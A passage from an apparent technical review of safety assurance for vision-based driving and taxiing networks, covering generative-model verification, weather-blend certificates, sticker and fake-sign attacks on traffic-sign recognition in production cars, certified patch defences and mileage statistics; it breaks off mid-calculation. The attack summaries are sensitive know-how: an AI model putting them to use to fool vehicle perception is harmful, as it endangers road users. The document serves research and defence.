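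Researchers have therefore looked for smaller sets of images that still contain realistic changes. Some train a network to generate the images, while Ghalan and colleagues blend pairs of simulated images.

### Generated pictures of a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) A camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B photographs the runway. From each picture, the network estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centreline and its heading error *θ*, the angle between its nose and the runway. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle *φ*, and the aircraft moves:

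$$\phi=-0.74\,p-0.44\,\theta,\qquad p\leftarrow p+v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

Here *v* is the speed, 5 metres per second, Δ*t* is the time step and *L* is the distance between the front and back wheels, also 5 metres. The pictures come from X-Plane 11, a flight simulator, and the system shrinks them to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Each picture still has 128 numbers, far too many to divide the space of possible pictures into boxes.

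Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce the pictures. In a GAN, a network called the generator learns to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. This generator takes four numbers: *p*, *θ* and two latent variables. The latent variables have no assigned meaning, but they account for differences between pictures taken at the same *p* and *θ*, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.

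Joining the generator to the steering network produces one larger network with four inputs and a steering angle as its output. The perturbation set is a box again, and the methods that work for ACAS Xu apply. The proof has four steps:

1. Divide positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees into 128 by 128 cells, 16,384 in all.
2. For each cell, use branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angle over every position, heading and latent value.
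3. Work out which cells the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
4. Search backwards from the cells beyond the runway's edges to find every start that might lead there, and search forwards from a set of starts to find where the aircraft ends up.

The runway's edges are 10 metres either side of the centreline. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position, provided its heading error is fairly small. The proof is inconclusive for starts near an edge with the nose pointing outwards, and many of those starts probably do take the aircraft off the runway. At a heading error of 30 degrees the aircraft moves sideways at 2.5 metres per second, so if it starts one metre inside the edge, it leaves the runway in 0.4 seconds. Katz and colleagues also showed that, from headings within 10 degrees of straight, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds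 to a small region near the centre and stays there.

The original method bounded the steering angle separately from the position that caused it, and rounded the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues later kept the link between position and steering and analysed two steps at once, which reduced the final region from 661 cells to 240. Each cell spans about 17 centimetres by half a degree.

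All these proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues found that it often produced flawed images when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This is sensible, but it makes the perturbation set depend on the generator's flaws as well as on what a camera captures.

Katz and colleagues checked the generator by using a verifier to find the closest generated picture to each training picture. A generator trained in a different way left out large parts of the centreline dashes, so a proof that used it would have ignored most pictures with a dash in view. The generator they chose did much better, and its worst match had a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line. This check can't reveal conditions missing from the training pictures, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They left other weather,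 other times of day and pixel noise to future work.

Tests of a different network for the same task suggest how much those omissions matter. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes X-Plane simulations that varied the time of day, cloud and rain while an experimental Boeing network steered. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of about 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway.

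Fremont and colleagues traced the failures to dim early-morning light, a crossing with another runway and the aircraft's own shadow on clear afternoons. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, the aircraft passed every test it had failed, which showed that the network had caused the failures, not the steering rule. Retraining on more varied images cut runway exits to 0.6%, although 17% of runs still missed the requirement. An image generator trained without runway crossings or moving shadows is unlikely to produce them, so a proof based on it could hold even if the aircraft drove off the runway in those conditions.

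Pixel noise can also prevent the aircraft from reliably returning to the centreline. *SAVER* (2024) tested the taxiing task by sampling, with random noise added to every pixel of the shrunken picture and the aircraft starting 5 metres off centre. The test used 381 samples, enough to estimate a probability to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence. It found that the aircraft could not achieve a 90% probability of getting within one metre of the centreline over 100 metres.

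### From generated pictures to the camera

Later work has tried to carry the proof over from generated pictures to real ones. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, add a margin around the generated pictures. Write *h(s, ω)* for the camera's picture when the vehicle is in state *s* and the surroundings are *ω*, and *g(s, z)* for the generated picture with latent values *z*. They assume that

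$$\sup_{s,\omega}\ \inf_{z}\ \|h(s,\omega)-g(s,z)\|\le\varepsilon$$

If every combination of state and surroundings has a generated picture within *ε* of the camera's picture, then a proof that covers the generated pictures and everything within *ε* of them also covers the camera's pictures.

Ma and colleagues combine this worst-case treatment of the scenery with statistics on where the vehicle starts. They drew 2,000 starting states at random and ran the verifier on each. If it proves a share *q* of them safe, then with probability 1 − *δ* over that draw, the true share of safe starts is at least

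$$q-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\times 2000}}$$

For *δ* = 1% the deduction is 3.6 percentage points, so even a perfect score would guarantee safety from only 96.4% of starts.

The reasoning is valid, but nobody can check the assumption, because it concerns all possible surroundings and a developer has only a finite number of pictures. Choosing *ε* also raises the same problem as norm balls. A small *ε* excludes unexpected shadows, but one large enough to include any shadow also admits pictures that no camera could form. Ma and colleagues took a step towards real cameras by adjusting a generator using 400 photographs from a 1:10 scale car in a model town, though the generator's pictures were still only 8 by 16 grey pixels.

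In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare paths instead of pictures. They run the system twice from the same state, once with the camera and once with generated pictures, and record how far apart the two paths get. They then use conformal inference to set a limit on this gap. With 99 recorded pairs, for example, the gap in a new run stays below the fifth-largest recorded gap with probability at least 95%. Finally, they enlarge the reachable set by that limit.

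The 95% probability is over the random draw of both the recorded runs and the new run. Like other statistical assurance, it doesn't carry over from clear weather to fog. The experiments used simulated textbook tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Geng and colleagues' generator also has no latent variables, so it produces exactly one image for each state. This keeps the bounds tight, but the proof doesn't cover any variation in light or weather.

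Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the latent variables but make each one a physical quantity, such as lighting, with a stated range. An engineer can then see which conditions a proof is meant to cover. Their generators are also more accurate. On taxiing images held out of training, one with 50,000 parameters had a typical pixel error of 0.037, compared with 0.041 for the 232,000-parameter generator that Katz and colleagues verified.

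Their verification results are for emergency braking, where a network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from 32-by-32-pixel images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A grid of 10,000 cells covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. A cell counts as unsafe if the researchers found a collision from at least one starting point inside it.

| Pictures | Verified by | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Hours on graphics processors |
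|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from a GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, from the same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, with physical latent variables | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe because the car cannot brake hard enough. Full braking slows the car by 7.9 metres per second every second, so stopping from 30 metres per second takes about 57 metres. By the same calculation, no controller could stop in time from nearly a third of the grid.

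Searching backwards from the collision settled 3,774 cells, which was most of the progress on the grey pictures. In colour, all but three of the cells still undecided are ones the verifier had not yet analysed. But the colour result required a simpler network for estimating distance, with an average error of 0.38 metres. The network in the original benchmark had an average error of 0.17 metres but is much slower to verify. Akinwande and colleagues also state that no formal guarantee links their generated pictures to the camera, and the camera in their experiments was simulated.

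### Blending clear and degraded pictures

Ghalan and colleagues do without a trained generator. In CARLA, they render the view from the same camera position twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or under a low sun. For each camera position and direction, which they call a pose *p*, they define

$$x_p(s)=x_p^{\text{clear}}+s\,\bigl(x_p^{\text{cond}}-x_p^{\text{clear}}\bigr),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

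The number *s* sets the strength of the disturbance. The picture is clear at *s* = 0, fully degraded at *s* = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The perturbation set at each pose is therefore a line of pictures with one unknown, which is much easier to verify than a ball with thousands of unknowns.

They had tried simpler ways to get degraded pictures. A standard fog formula produced pictures that resembled CARLA's, but the steering network reacted to them far more strongly than to the rendered fog. A collection of real photographs pairs clear and bad-weather views of the same places, but the two views come from separate drives, so the camera position changes along with the weather. Rain was also unsuitable because CARLA draws it with a random element that changes over time.

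The ends of each line match the simulator, but the blends between them may not look like any real weather. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If full-strength fog lets through half the light from an object 10 metres away, then from 50 metres it lets through about 3%, and fog half as dense lets through 18%. The half-strength blend lets through 52%, because half of it is the clear picture. Distant lane markings are therefore much easier to see in the blend than in the thinner fog. The other conditions have similar problems. As the sun sinks, the edge of a shadow moves across the road, but in the blends the whole shadow fades in at once.

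The car is a simulated Tesla Model 3. A separate controller holds it at 20 miles per hour, so the network only steers. Ghalan and colleagues trained two networks for a highway loop and two for an arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and the other on all four conditions. They kept the networks small so that a verifier could handle them. The smallest has 5,152 ReLU units and the largest has 101,888.

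### From lane width to a steering tolerance

The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide including its mirrors, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres to spare on each side. To turn this distance into a limit on steering, Ghalan and colleagues use a simple model of a car. A constant steering error Δ*δ* makes the heading drift at a rate of *v*Δ*δ*/*L*, where *v* is the speed and *L* the distance between the axles. The heading error grows in proportion to time, so the sideways movement grows with its square. After *T* seconds it is

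$$y(T)=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

Setting *y* to 0.668 metres and solving for Δ*δ* gives the largest error the car can absorb. The network expresses steering as a fraction of its limit, *δ*<sub>max</sub> = 70 degrees, so the tolerance is

$$\delta_{\text{tol}}=\frac{2L\times 0.668}{v^2\,T^2\,\delta_{\max}}=0.0120$$

with *v* = 8.94 metres per second, *L* = 3.005 metres, *T* = 1.85 seconds and *δ*<sub>max</sub> in radians. That is 0.84 degrees of steering. The time *T* stands for how long an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to the highway laps, using the steering bias at which cars began to leave the lane, and then used the same value on the arterial road.

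The verifier bounds Δ<sub>*p*</sub>(*s*), the steering on the blended picture minus the steering on the clear picture at the same pose. It uses CROWN, whose bounds loosen as the set gets wider, so Ghalan and colleagues cut the range of *s* into 16 sub-intervals at each pose and bound each one separately. With only four, the bound for one test case came out at 1.07 times the tolerance. They then average over all *P* poses on the road, and a network gets a certificate if

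$$\max_{s_1,\dots,s_P}\ \left|\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Delta_p(s_p)\right|\ \le\ \delta_{\text{tol}}$$

Each pose may have its own strength *s<sub>p</sub>*. The average has a separate term for each pose, so picking the worst strength at each pose on its own gives the worst average. With ten strengths at each of the arterial road's 133 poses, running the network on 1,330 pictures would be enough to find the worst combination. This avoids trying all 10<sup>133</sup> combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues point out are far too many to drive or sample. The proof's advantage over this search is that it also covers every strength between those ten.

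The averaging is harder to justify, because the tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, during which the car travels about 17 metres, but the average runs over the whole road. A network that steered twice the tolerance to the left through one bend and twice the tolerance to the right through the next could leave its lane in both, yet the two errors would cancel in the average. Ghalan and colleagues had first tested the single worst picture, but that test rejected networks that drive cleanly. Their certificate therefore proves a limit on the average steering bias, but only driving the car can show whether it stays in its lane.

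### Sixteen test cases

Ghalan and colleagues had each network steer the car for three laps in each condition and compared the outcome with the verifier's result. The distances in the table are the furthest the car strayed from the centre of its lane, and the limit is 0.668 metres.

| Network trained on | Condition | Highway: distance | Highway: certificate | Arterial: distance | Arterial: certificate |
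|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Clear | 0.28 m | Yes (automatic) | 0.42 m | Yes (automatic) |
| Clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes | Left its lane | No |
| Clear only | Night | Left its lane | No | Left its lane | No |
| Clear only | Low sun | Left its lane | No | Left its lane | No |
| All four | Clear | 0.12 m | Yes (automatic) | 0.40 m | Yes (automatic) |
| All four | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes | 0.59 m | No |
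| All four | Night | 0.26 m | Yes | 0.30 m | No |
| All four | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes | 0.67 m | Yes |

The four clear cases pass automatically, because the verifier measures steering against the clear picture and finds no difference. In the other twelve, no certified network left its lane. The verifier's answer matched the driving in all six highway cases and in four of the six arterial ones. The highway matches are weaker evidence because Ghalan and colleagues chose both the averaging and the value of *T* on that road, so the arterial road was the only independent test.

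One arterial certificate also went to the network trained on all four conditions, which used its entire budget by straying 0.67 metres under a low sun. The certificate limits only the extra steering error that the low sun causes, and this network already strayed 0.40 metres in clear conditions.

### Failures at intermediate strength

On the arterial road, the network trained only on clear pictures left its lane on every lap in fog and under a low sun. A verifier that checked only the fully degraded pictures would still have certified it in both conditions, because the average bias at full strength was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 under a low sun. The bias was largest partway along the blend, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at strength 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at strength 0.60 under a low sun. On the highway, no single strength was worse than full strength in any of the six cases.

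A network's steering does not necessarily change in proportion to *s*. A half-blended picture can contain both the lane markings of the clear picture and the shadow edges of the degraded one, and a network that never saw this combination in training may respond to both. Errors at different poses might also be in the same direction at one strength and cancel at another.

The cars that left their lanes were driving in the full-strength condition, where the average bias was within the tolerance, so the bias at strength 0.41 or 0.60 can't have pushed them out. The driving results therefore don't support Ghalan and colleagues' conclusion that the failures lay between the test cases and that checking the whole range of strengths found them. More likely, the errors were large in some places but cancelled out in the average over the whole road. In these two cases, images that the cars never encountered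 caused the verifier to withhold the certificate.

The intermediate peaks could still point to real dangers, since a policy that works in thick fog might fail in thin fog. Ghalan and colleagues plan to test this by driving at intermediate strengths. The low-sun result is more convincing than the fog result because it is almost twice the tolerance. The fog result exceeds the tolerance by 1%, and would not exceed it if *T* were 0.02 seconds shorter.

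### Clean laps without a certificate

The two disagreements are on the arterial road, where the network trained on all four conditions drove cleanly in fog and at night but got no certificate. No single strength of fog or darkness applied to the whole road pushes the network's average bias beyond the tolerance. When the strength can vary from pose to pose, the bias reaches 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and, in the opposite direction, 1.210 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues found the exact strengths that produce these values, so the network does violate the specification and a tighter verifier could not certify it.

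The specification is also unrealistic. It allows the fog to be thick at one pose, absent at the next, about 14 metres away, and thick again at the one after, always in whichever way pushes the steering to the same side. Real fog can be patchy, but its pattern doesn't depend on the network's weaknesses, and night doesn't come and go over such short distances. Limiting how quickly the strength of the fog or darkness can change along the road would make the specification more realistic, but the poses would then depend on one another, and the verifier could no longer treat each one separately.

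Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway result stays the same over a range of *T* whose maximum is 1.7 times its minimum. The range includes 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a surprised driver. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of *T*, so it would be 52% larger at 1.5 seconds than at 1.85, and the worst biases they found in fog and at night would be only 0.78 and 0.80 of the tolerance. The highway results don't establish which value is right, but the choice could determine whether the network is certified on the arterial road.

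Other evidence suggests that the verifier's cautious result for fog on this road was justified. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more networks on all four conditions and tested them for 83 laps under a stricter pass mark. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

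## Traffic sign recognition: what attack tests show

An attacker can adapt to a steering network's weaknesses, unlike fog or darkness. Traffic signs are easy targets because anyone can put a sticker on one in a public place. Most research on this threat uses attack tests, and their results look contradictory. Stickers fooled a network in every laboratory picture, but attacks of the same kind mostly failed on production cars.

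### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a network would report a 45 mph speed limit. The stickers resembled graffiti or abstract art, which drivers tend to ignore. The attackers had full access to the network (a white-box setting).

They tested the stickers in two stages. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. On the road, they drove towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, filmed it with a phone and used every tenth frame. A picture counted only if the network recognised the sign from the same position without stickers.

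The best design made the network classify the sign as a speed limit sign in all 15 laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of the frames from the moving car. A design that imitated written graffiti succeeded in 10 of the 15. Against another network, trained mainly on German signs, abstract stickers succeeded in 12 of 15 laboratory pictures and 87.5% of frames.

Eykholt and colleagues trained both networks themselves, and the one behind the 100% figure distinguished only 17 kinds of sign. Some of its errors were narrow. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, it scored the speed limit at 0.37 and the stop sign at 0.31. The researchers also cropped every picture by hand. When they cropped more loosely, the share of pictures labelled as the speed limit fell to 70%, although 90% were still mislabelled. A car has no one to crop its pictures, so it needs a detector, a network that finds and names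 signs in the whole scene.

### The same attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's camera system in real driving. The paper called this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, but success on one system doesn't show how many others are vulnerable.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They rebuilt three published hiding attacks, which aim to stop a system from detecting a sign. One was a detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' attack. Since the cars' networks were secret, Wang and colleagues designed the stickers against two public networks and tested whether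 they also worked on the cars.

Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, with one car recognising both. Three attacks, two public networks and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each one in three drives. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the average was 51.6% when attacks made on one network were tried on another.

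Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised speed-limit signs under all six attacks. The published rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. One successful attack had a transfer rate of 18.9% in its original paper, while the attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

The two averages measure slightly different things. The original papers mostly measured success per video frame, whereas Wang and colleagues checked whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. Their measure is closer to the actual risk, but their tests were small. An attack that works on 63% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about one time in twenty. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, for safety. At that speed, a car has about 22 seconds to detect a sign over the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph.

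Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested only one model each from four of those brands. They also left out attacks that make a system mistake one sign for another, which is what Eykholt and colleagues originally set out to do.

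### Why remembering a sign matters

Wang and colleagues found that some cars store the type and position of a detected sign. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a fake sign appear, it has to work only once. Divide the approach into *m* short periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and let *f<sub>j</sub>* be the attack's success rate in period *j*. Wang and colleagues' estimates then amount to

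$$P(\text{hide})=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j,\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five periods, it hides a real sign on only 3.1% of approaches, because it must succeed in all five periods. A fake sign needs to appear in only one period, so the attack succeeds on 96.9% of approaches. Counting frames would give a success rate of 50% for both attacks.

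The researchers applied fuller versions of these formulas to measurements on research networks. In the white-box setting, the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success against a system with memory was only 6.6%. Between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, the attack worked in only 10% of frames. Attacks carried over to six other networks worked in 39.1% of frames on average, but in an estimated 12.6% of approaches against a system with memory.

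Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one period is independent of success in the next. A sticker that works at 20 metres may well work at 15 metres too, because the network and the light are the same. If all five periods succeeded or failed together, the attacker would hide the sign on half of all approaches, not 3.1%.

Memory can't explain every failed attack on the production cars either. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Differences between the public networks and the cars' own networks probably account for much of the attacks' low success rate. An attacker who obtained a car's network, or bought the car and tested stickers on it, might succeed considerably more often.

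### Fake signs

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested the appearance attack, which memory makes easier. (This is Chen Ma's group, not the Ma and colleagues who studied generated camera pictures.) They printed images that detectors take for traffic signs but most people don't. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that such an image contained a real sign.

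The researchers drove two production cars past the images ten times in each arrangement, clearing the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a sign that wasn't there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. This is far above the 6.67% success rate for hiding attacks. The memory formulas predict a higher rate, but the two studies also used different attacks and signs.

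These runs measured what appeared on the display. The researchers tested braking only in a simulator, where a driving system stopped for a fake stop sign in all ten runs. Displaying a false speed limit may do little harm if a person is driving, but a car that slows down by itself in response could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. A laboratory attack rate can overstate the danger because later parts of the system may correct the error, but the system's memory can also retain a sign that was falsely detected for only a second.

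### Defences that passed their authors' tests

A low attack rate can also understate the danger, because a better attack may exist. This has happened with many published defences. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. For example, a defence that first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels disrupts PGD's calculation of each pixel's effect, because a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding. PGD then has no direction in which to change the picture, although pictures that fool the network still exist. The three researchers designed attacks that worked around the disruption and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

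Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had tried to do this. The developers' attacks had been too weak or had aimed at the wrong part of the defence. Experiments cited in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also exposed weaknesses in several patch defences that had no proofs.

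Standard attack suites have since made careless testing less common. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks that the tester doesn't have to tune. One doesn't use gradients, so it can expose a defence that only disrupts gradients. But a fixed suite can't adapt to a new defence, and AutoAttack's usual tests search norm balls, which don't describe the changes that stickers make to a sign.

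Some defenses are still tested without adaptive attacks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a training method tested on a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars across it. Four networks each classified photographs taken from four distances. Of the 16 classifications, 6 were correct with conventional training and 12 with the new method. The attack had been designed against other networks, and the paper leaves tests of attackers with direct access to the defended network for future work. The result shows an improvement against those bars, but not how well the method would work against bars designed to defeat it.

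### Certificates against patches

PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) can prove that no single patch up to a stated size will change the classifier's answer, whatever the attacker puts on the patch. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 43 kinds of German traffic signs. The perturbation set contains every picture that differs from the original only within one square, placed anywhere and covering 2.4% of the picture. On a stop sign 76 centimetres high that fills the picture, the square would be about 12 centimetres across.

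The defence blacks out parts of the picture with square masks. For a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 picture, it uses 36 masks, each 9 by 9, starting every five pixels across and down. Horizontally, any patch starts at most four pixels after some mask does and is five pixels wide, so it ends within that mask's nine pixels. The same holds vertically, so at least one mask always covers the whole patch.

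To classify a picture, PatchCleanser follows three steps:

1. Run the network once under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the answer never changes, return it.
3. If no mask passes step 2, return the majority answer.

To certify a picture, the tester checks the unaltered version, whose true label the tester knows. The network has to label it correctly under each of the 36 masks alone and each of the 630 pairs of masks, which takes 666 runs.

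If the original picture passes, no patch in the set can change the final answer. Call the mask that covers the patch *M*. Under *M*, the attacked picture is identical to the original, so the answer is correct, and adding a second mask doesn't change it. If all the answers in step 1 agree, they must therefore be correct. A mask that gives a wrong answer fails step 2, because adding *M* hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority answer is wrong, *M* gives a different answer and passes step 2, so the defence returns the correct label.

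### What the certificates cost

With a conventionally trained network, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of the signs. A sign's label often depends on a small symbol in the centre that a mask can hide. In a smaller network, masks at the border caused errors on about 3% of pictures, compared with 50 to 59% for the four central masks. With that network, none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits.

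Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on pictures with pairs of masks applied, mostly near the centre. This raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 60.0%. The table compares this accuracy with results for other pictures. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser.

| Pictures | Defence | Patch size | Accuracy with no defence or special training | Accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy |
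|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | PatchCleanser, conventional training | 2.4% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| Traffic signs | PatchCleanser, training with mask pairs | 2.4% | 99.2% | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PatchCleanser | 2.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet | PatchCleanser | 2% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | PatchCURE | 2% | Not reported | 81.4% | 53.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures and the PatchCleanser figures for ImageNet come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and the PatchCURE figures come from Zhou and colleagues. The networks differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Saxena and colleagues report that their training lowers accuracy on unaltered signs by 2.4 percentage points, but that figure compares two defended networks. Compared with an undefended network, the drop is 5.5 points.

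The defended network classified 85.7% of the signs correctly when they were attacked with computed patches. The patches were designed against the network without its defence, so an adaptive attack might lower that figure. Accuracy on these test pictures against the worst possible patch is therefore between 60.0% and 85.7%.

Part of this gap arises because the method requires more than resistance to a small patch. Certifying a picture against a patch that covers 2.4% of it requires the network to recognise the sign with up to about 18% of the picture blacked out. If two masks hide everything that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign, the network can classify at most one of the two signs correctly. Smaller masks would hide less, but covering every position would take more of them. For this reason, *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes the number of masks as a computing budget.

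PatchCleanser already requires a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues report that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with it takes 38 to 40 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly three seconds per picture. A tester can do this in advance, but in use the defence must run the network at least 36 times per picture instead of once, and more when the runs give different answers.

Lyu and colleagues try to avoid the second round of masking, and they report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for the same patch size. Their masks cover every possible patch exactly *k* times. When the masked images give different labels, the defence returns a label that appears exactly *k* times, or the majority label if there is none. This rule appears to allow errors. If the six masks that cover a patch give the correct label, and a seventh that doesn't cover it does too, the correct label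 appears seven times instead of six. The defence may then return the majority label, which could be wrong. Unless a further argument rules this case out, the 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

### Signs that someone has already altered

PatchCleanser's certificate is computed from a clean picture, but a car's camera may only capture the sign with the sticker already on it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the check can't succeed on such a picture if the patch changes the network's prediction on the unmasked picture. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, so the predictions disagree. The defence may still return the correct label, but it can't certify that label from the patched picture.

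MRCert uses up to four masks at once and can certify some pictures that already contain a patch. Its developers attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of each picture. Of the pictures that the attack caused the network to misclassify, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, while PatchCURE certified none. The guarantee applies only to pictures with at most one patch.

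That assumption excludes the best-known physical attacks. Eykholt and colleagues used several separate stickers, and the two bars on the 35 mph sign covered about 19% of its surface. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a leading alternative could certify any picture against two patches each covering at least 4.6% of it. These certificates also concern only the label of a real sign, so they don't rule out a detector finding a sign in one of Chen Ma and colleagues' printed images.

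### Traffic signs as a test for verifiers

The annual competition for verifiers has included a traffic-sign benchmark that uses norm balls instead of patches. It has 45 instances on three binarized networks, whose weights and internal values are mostly limited to −1 and +1 so that they can run on simple hardware. In each instance, the verifier must determine whether the label can change when every pixel may change by up to a set amount, from 1 to 15 brightness levels out of 255.

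Binarized networks are difficult both to attack with gradients and to verify. Their units jump from −1 to +1 when the input crosses zero, and the gradient is zero everywhere else, so it gives an attack no direction to follow. The defences that Athalye and his colleagues broke also left attacks without useful gradients. A verifier can bound a ReLU between two lines that get closer together as the input range narrows. For a binarized unit, the gap between the bounds at zero remains 2 however narrow the range becomes, so the verifier has to determine whether each unit's input is above or below zero.

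Rounding can also push a unit across the jump. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers of the 2026 competition checked every reported counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment. They acknowledge that results very close to a boundary can still depend on that environment.

A black sticker on a white part of a sign can change a pixel by more than 200 levels, so even a proof at the largest radius wouldn't cover it. A developer who wanted protection against both stickers and faint changes to the whole picture would need a certificate for each, and a third for attacks that combine them.

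## Driverless fleets: evidence from miles driven

A patch certificate covers one network's label for one sign. Companies that run driverless taxis need evidence about the whole car, and they mostly publish its crash rate over many miles. This rate provides statistical assurance based on inputs from ordinary traffic.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a system has the same small chance *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials, and never fails. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make this chance only 5%:

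$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. Statisticians call the resulting bound, 3/*n*, the rule of three. The 5% is the chance that a system with a failure rate of 3/*n* has no failures in *n* trials.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, and setting the bound 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* = 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do so without a death. With one death, the bound rises to 4.74/*n* and the required distance to 435 million miles.

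Those miles would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. It takes far more to show a modest improvement, because the test has to separate two similar rates. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over a distance in which *B* people would die at the human rate, the cars should see 0.8*B* deaths, with a standard deviation of √(0.8*B*). For 95% confidence, the difference has to exceed 1.645 standard deviations:

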